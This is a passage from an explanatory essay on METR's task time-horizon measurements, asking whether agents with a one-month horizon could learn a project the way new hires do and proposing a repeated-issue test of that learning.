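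METR's definition of a long task gives the argument some support. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that succeeds at a month-long task of this kind has to learn from its own work and apply those lessons much later.

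New hires also learn from their colleagues, and none of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person. METR points out that most month-long jobs require collaboration, so its tasks can't measure how much feedback from a manager an agent with a very long horizon would need. One commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* compared an agent with a one-month horizon to a smart intern. Another objected that the benchmark trend leads only to "a programming savant with almost no ability to interact with colleagues" or find new context.

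Some long jobs require almost no learning about a project. *I Underestimated AI Capabilities Again*, by a member of METR's staff, mentions agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The agents did this imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons would have suggested. These jobs were very well specified. The requirements for a C compiler are public, and a program can test many of them. Writing one shows that an agent can keep a long job going, but not that it can find out what a particular team cares about.

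The argument also assumes that the agent keeps what it has learned. In the example above, onboarding plus one task takes 168 hours, almost exactly a one-month horizon. If METR's trend carried over to onboarding, an agent with that horizon would have about a 50% chance of learning the project and finishing one day's work. The new hire could then do another task the next day in only eight hours, but an agent without lasting memory would have to spend the equivalent of another month relearning the project, with the same risk of failure.

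One month is only a rough threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that employees often become productive midway through onboarding. If onboarding takes a year, that midpoint is six months, and agents would need another 2.6 doublings after reaching a one-month horizon, or about 18 months at the long-run rate. Rein starts to worry much earlier, at a horizon of about 40 hours, when he thinks people could plausibly delegate weeks of work to AI systems. An agent wouldn't need to acquire context by itself for that, because a person could supply it and divide up the work.

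Evaluators could test the assumption about learning by giving an agent a series of ordinary issues in one repository, letting it keep notes, and checking whether it needs less help with the twentieth issue than with the first. This would not require month-long tasks. New hires working through the same series would show how much improvement to expect.
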